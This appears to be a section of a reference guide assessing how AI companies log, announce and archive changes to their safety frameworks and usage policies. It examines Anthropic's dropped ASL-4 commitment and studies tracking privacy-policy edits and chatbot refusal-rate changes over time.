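The table applies the seven tests from the start of this reference to the main records. "None known" means there is no evidence of the practice, which doesn't prove the company never does it.

| Record | Dated? | Old text public? | Exact change shown? | Reasons given? | Notice before effect? | Readers notified? | Outside copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
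| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes | Some versions | Often | Usually same day | News posts for major versions | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Not linked from version 2 | No | For some changes | None known | Blog post | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | No | For some versions | None known | Blog posts, but no new one for version 3.1 | Not established |
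| OpenAI, usage policies | Yes | Previous version only | No | Vaguely | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | Sign-up form | Yes |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Yes | Yes, from February 2025 | Yes | Sometimes | None known | Release notes | Yes, anyone can clone it |
| Anthropic, transparency hub | Yes | Half-yearly copies | No | None known | None known | None known | In part |
| Google, AI principles page | No | Only in a 2018 blog post | No | In general terms | None known | Blog post | Yes |

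No record passes every test. The Model Spec's comes closest and is the only one that shows the exact change for every release in its archive.

OpenAI's usage policies are the only documents here with real advance notice of changes, probably because customers may have to alter their products to comply. When OpenAI narrows a promise to test its models, nobody outside the company has to adapt, so it has less commercial reason to give warning.

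### How the records failed

| What went wrong | Examples | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Meta's altered file, still labelled version 1.1; the overwritten principles on Google's AI site | An outside copy |
| Vague or incomplete entry | OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare"; Anthropic's removal of separate reviewers in version 3.1 | The old text or a redline |
| Entry without publicity | The footnote on insiders in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy; its dropped promise to define the next safety level | A news post or a message to subscribers |
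| Commitment outside the versioned text | The White House pledges on Anthropic's hub; its policy on reporting noncompliance, which staff received weeks before the public | A dated history for the other page |

These examples aren't a fair sample of silent or badly recorded edits. Anthropic appears often partly because it leaves its old policies online, where critics can find them. If a developer overwrites a page that nobody has saved, the edit will never appear in a table like this one. A long list of known lapses may therefore reflect a good archive, and ranking developers by the number of cases against them would be a mistake.

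The examples also show that no single practice is enough. An email to every customer wouldn't have made OpenAI's January 2024 entry clearer, and a redline of Anthropic's scaling policy wouldn't have covered the pledges on the company's hub.

### The promise to define the next safety level

In the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set out rules for ASL-2, the level of its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level of risk. It didn't want to write rules for more distant levels that would soon be out of date. Instead it promised to have each new set of rules ready before it needed them, and it made this promise in three places:

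- In the description of the framework, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3".
- In the list of commitments, it promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models.
- In the table of safety levels, it promised to define both the capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. These evaluations are tests meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level.

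Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The same day, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had abandoned the promise without flagging it. Lovely pointed out that the policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic had just "ruled out" that the new model needed the ASL-4 Standard.

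A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this reply to the article but noted that the 2023 promise had also covered warning sign evaluations. Lovely also acknowledged that a redline linked from Anthropic's policy page discussed the change, although the main version history did not flag it. An Anthropic employee publicly called the claim about ASL-4 false, citing two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4.

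The changelog entry for October 2024 doesn't mention the promise. In it, Anthropic explained that "ASL" now referred only to safeguards and no longer to models, and that it would stop relying on tests specified in advance and instead argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A careful reader might have guessed that this affected the promised tests for ASL-4. In the summary of that version, Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. It wasn't late yet, because all its models were still at ASL-2.

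In its changelog entry for 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This entry was public 52 days before Lovely's article and would have been a better answer than the October 2024 revision, whose changelog entry doesn't address the point.

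On its web page, however, Anthropic described the March 2025 revision as "minor updates". It announced the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but didn't mention the earlier commitment that this replaced. Lovely was right about the page, because someone who read only that would have thought Anthropic had added a commitment, when it had replaced one.

The redline probably didn't help much either. Lovely probably meant the redline for version 2.2, which came out after Anthropic had dropped the promise. It would not have marked the deletion as a change, and would have contained the explanation only in a reprinted changelog entry.

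Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 depends on what the term covers. Version 2.1 includes CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added this threshold when it set out which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards, which supports the company's reply.

AI R&D-4 is weaker support, because this AI research threshold triggered the ASL-3 Security Standard and the "4" in its name is not a safety level. The ASL-4 safeguards also seem to have been undefined, since the glossary has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 Standards but none for ASL-4.

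Anthropic must have had some tests for higher risks, because it used them to rule out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4. But in 2023 it promised to define the tests before training, and it is unclear when it did so. Lovely described the promise as being about releasing models, which is more lenient than the original wording.

Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because it had already removed the promise. A reader of the article also argued in its defence that it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed them. This argument would be less convincing under the 2023 text, where the duty began once a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, even if the company was unsure of the result.

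Under Zhu's criteria, Anthropic announced the edit in the changelog, so it was not strictly silent. But Anthropic did not announce it on the web page, where most people who wanted to know what had changed would probably have looked first, so "quietly" is a fair word for how it handled the edit.

Lovely proposed that companies clearly flag any change significant enough to need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This test wouldn't separate important changes from trivial ones, because under version 2.1 the Board approves every change to the policy after consulting the Trust, whose own approval isn't required. Zhu's criteria would separate them better, because they depend on how a change affects the commitment.

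Anthropic has since moved further from the 2023 approach. In an appendix to version 3.4, it says that listing specific controls for future capability levels is "overly rigid" and that it prefers to describe the kind of safety argument a developer should make.

### Over 3,000 edits to privacy policies

Disputes like this one can't show how often policies change, but *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts the edits to a related kind of document, the privacy policy. It covers 11 language model providers from five countries, with 74 historical versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, up to August 2025. The 74 versions come from nine of the providers. The study excludes the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the versions and Anthropic for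 13.

The researchers downloaded old versions from the Internet Archive and used software to compare consecutive versions. The software ignored identical sentences and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the similarity score was above 0.5, it recorded a modification; otherwise, it recorded a deletion. It counted unmatched new sentences as additions. The software found 3,463 edits, more than 50 per revision on average. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them.

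The invented developer's sentence shows what this method can and can't do. "We test every model before release." has 35 characters, and the version with "major" has 41. The software's standard formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total:

2 × 35 ÷ (35 + 41) ≈ 0.92

The software would therefore record the edit as a modification, but it would record a corrected spelling the same way. The researchers classified edits by subject, such as data collection or model training, not by whether the edits strengthened or weakened a commitment.

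They did notice some telling changes in the edits. One provider first said it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices". OpenAI made a commitment in its European policy firmer by removing "may" from a sentence about aggregating data, but later put it back.

Tao and colleagues also compared the revisions with a timeline of 18 events. Companies often updated their policies around the time they launched a product, but took longer to make changes after regulators acted. OpenAI expanded its policy about a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section on Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of personal data to train Grok. The researchers don't claim that the events caused the edits.

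The study is only indirect evidence on silent edits, because the researchers did not check which changes the companies had announced or logged. Most of the edits were additions, some of which gave users more information or control. The sample also excludes usage policies, and the Internet Archive may have missed texts that were online only briefly.

Even so, the study shows that outsiders can reconstruct years of revisions without a company's help, though it takes a lot of work. When a revision contains 50 edits, a reader without a good changelog could easily miss an important one.

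### Changes in behaviour that no document log would show

A company can also change how its models behave without changing any published policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system built to look for such changes. It regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia articles and records when they refuse.

The researchers chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored in China. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles and fixed the version of each, so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Wikipedia's neutral tone made it more likely that a refusal was due to an article's subject and not its style. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot roughly every two weeks in the summer of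 2025, and checked OpenAI's separate moderation filter weekly.

Refusals were rare overall. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's own description of GPT-5 as less likely to refuse. But the researchers also found sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced:

- Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals did not increase.
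- In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% about a week later.

The percentages make these changes look larger than they were. The increase for GPT-5 came from just two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

Models also give different answers to the same request, so the researchers ran some of the GPT-4.1 tests 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control article. If the 88% rate had applied all along, a single earlier test would have had only a 12% chance of avoiding an explicit refusal, so the model's behaviour probably changed.

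Another result is a warning against reading too much into a single test. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 repeats, although it had not refused the article in the regular tests. Two single tests of a model that refuses 75% of the time will give different results with this probability:

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%

A monitor that tests such an article once per round would record a change between rounds more than a third of the time, even if the model had stayed the same.

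Even a real change in refusals doesn't prove that OpenAI changed its policy. Dai and colleagues note that the Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion medication in the same week, but they call any link speculation. In their discussion, they also say that random variation or other system updates could explain the patterns. That fits the evidence better than the claim in their summary that the system can detect unannounced changes in company policies.

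The test also differs from normal use, since few people ask a chatbot to repeat a whole encyclopedia article. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model had repeated many longer articles.

Better monitoring would be expensive. The researchers estimate that testing these models weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees. Repeating every test 100 times would raise the cost to more than $1 million.

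None of this would appear in the history of the Model Spec or a usage policy, because OpenAI could have changed a filter or retrained a model without editing either text. A document log can show that a company changed its rules, but not whether its models followed. Behavioural tests like AI Watchman can detect a change in a model without showing who decided on it or why.

### Could logs backfire?

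A changelog makes a weakened promise more visible, so a company might prefer to put its promises on pages without one. Tao and colleagues found that providers move text out of their main privacy policies. In February 2025, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights to an addendum. Mistral moved information about outside service providers to its Trust Center. The researchers suggest that this lets a company revise one regional document without rewriting the main policy. They list 10 privacy policies and 52 supplements, 24 of which are Anthropic help articles, so someone who followed only the main policies would miss a lot of text.

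This doesn't show that keeping a changelog leads companies to move promises into other documents. Companies have other reasons to split up a long policy, such as different laws in different regions, and the study didn't compare companies that keep changelogs with companies that don't. A company can also move a promise and still preserve its history. Anthropic put its safety goals in a separate Roadmap, but it keeps the old wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed.

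Companies can answer the objection by logging the move. The entry would identify the promise, link to its new location and explain any change in wording, and the new page would need its own dated versions. Logging moves wouldn't help with promises that a company had only ever made on unlogged pages. Outside archives are the main protection for those promises, and they would have to track more than terms of service.

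A tidy log can also make a weakened promise look proper. When Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny, Anthropic's spokesperson described the approval process. That process may be rigorous, but readers can't judge from it whether the new promise is as good as the old one. A company that always amends its policy before acting against it can truthfully say it has never broken the policy, though many readers probably took the original promise to mean more than that.

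A changelog entry can also make a rule sound stricter than the policy's wording. In October 2024 Anthropic logged a change from testing every three months to every six, and gave a sensible reason. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the policy only required the company to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked every two months, it might find at five and a half months that no test was due, and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did require a full assessment at least every six months. The author accepted that this was the intention but wanted the company to say so directly.

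A formal changelog entry could plausibly lead people to judge a weaker promise more kindly, but nobody seems to have tested this. An experiment could show some readers the entry and others a plain comparison of the two promises, then ask both groups how much the commitment had changed. The disputes over Anthropic's policy suggest that careful readers aren't easily reassured. Lovely and Greenblatt both used the company's published texts to argue that it had backed away from its commitments, and without those texts the changes might have gone unnoticed.

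The risk is probably greater for readers who see only one entry at a time. Each entry compares a policy with the version just before it, so a promise can shrink in several well-explained steps without any entry showing the total change. Companies could fix this by briefly comparing each commitment with the first version. For the promise about ASL-4, two sentences would be enough: "In 2023 we promised to define the next safety level before training models that reached the current one. We no longer promise this."
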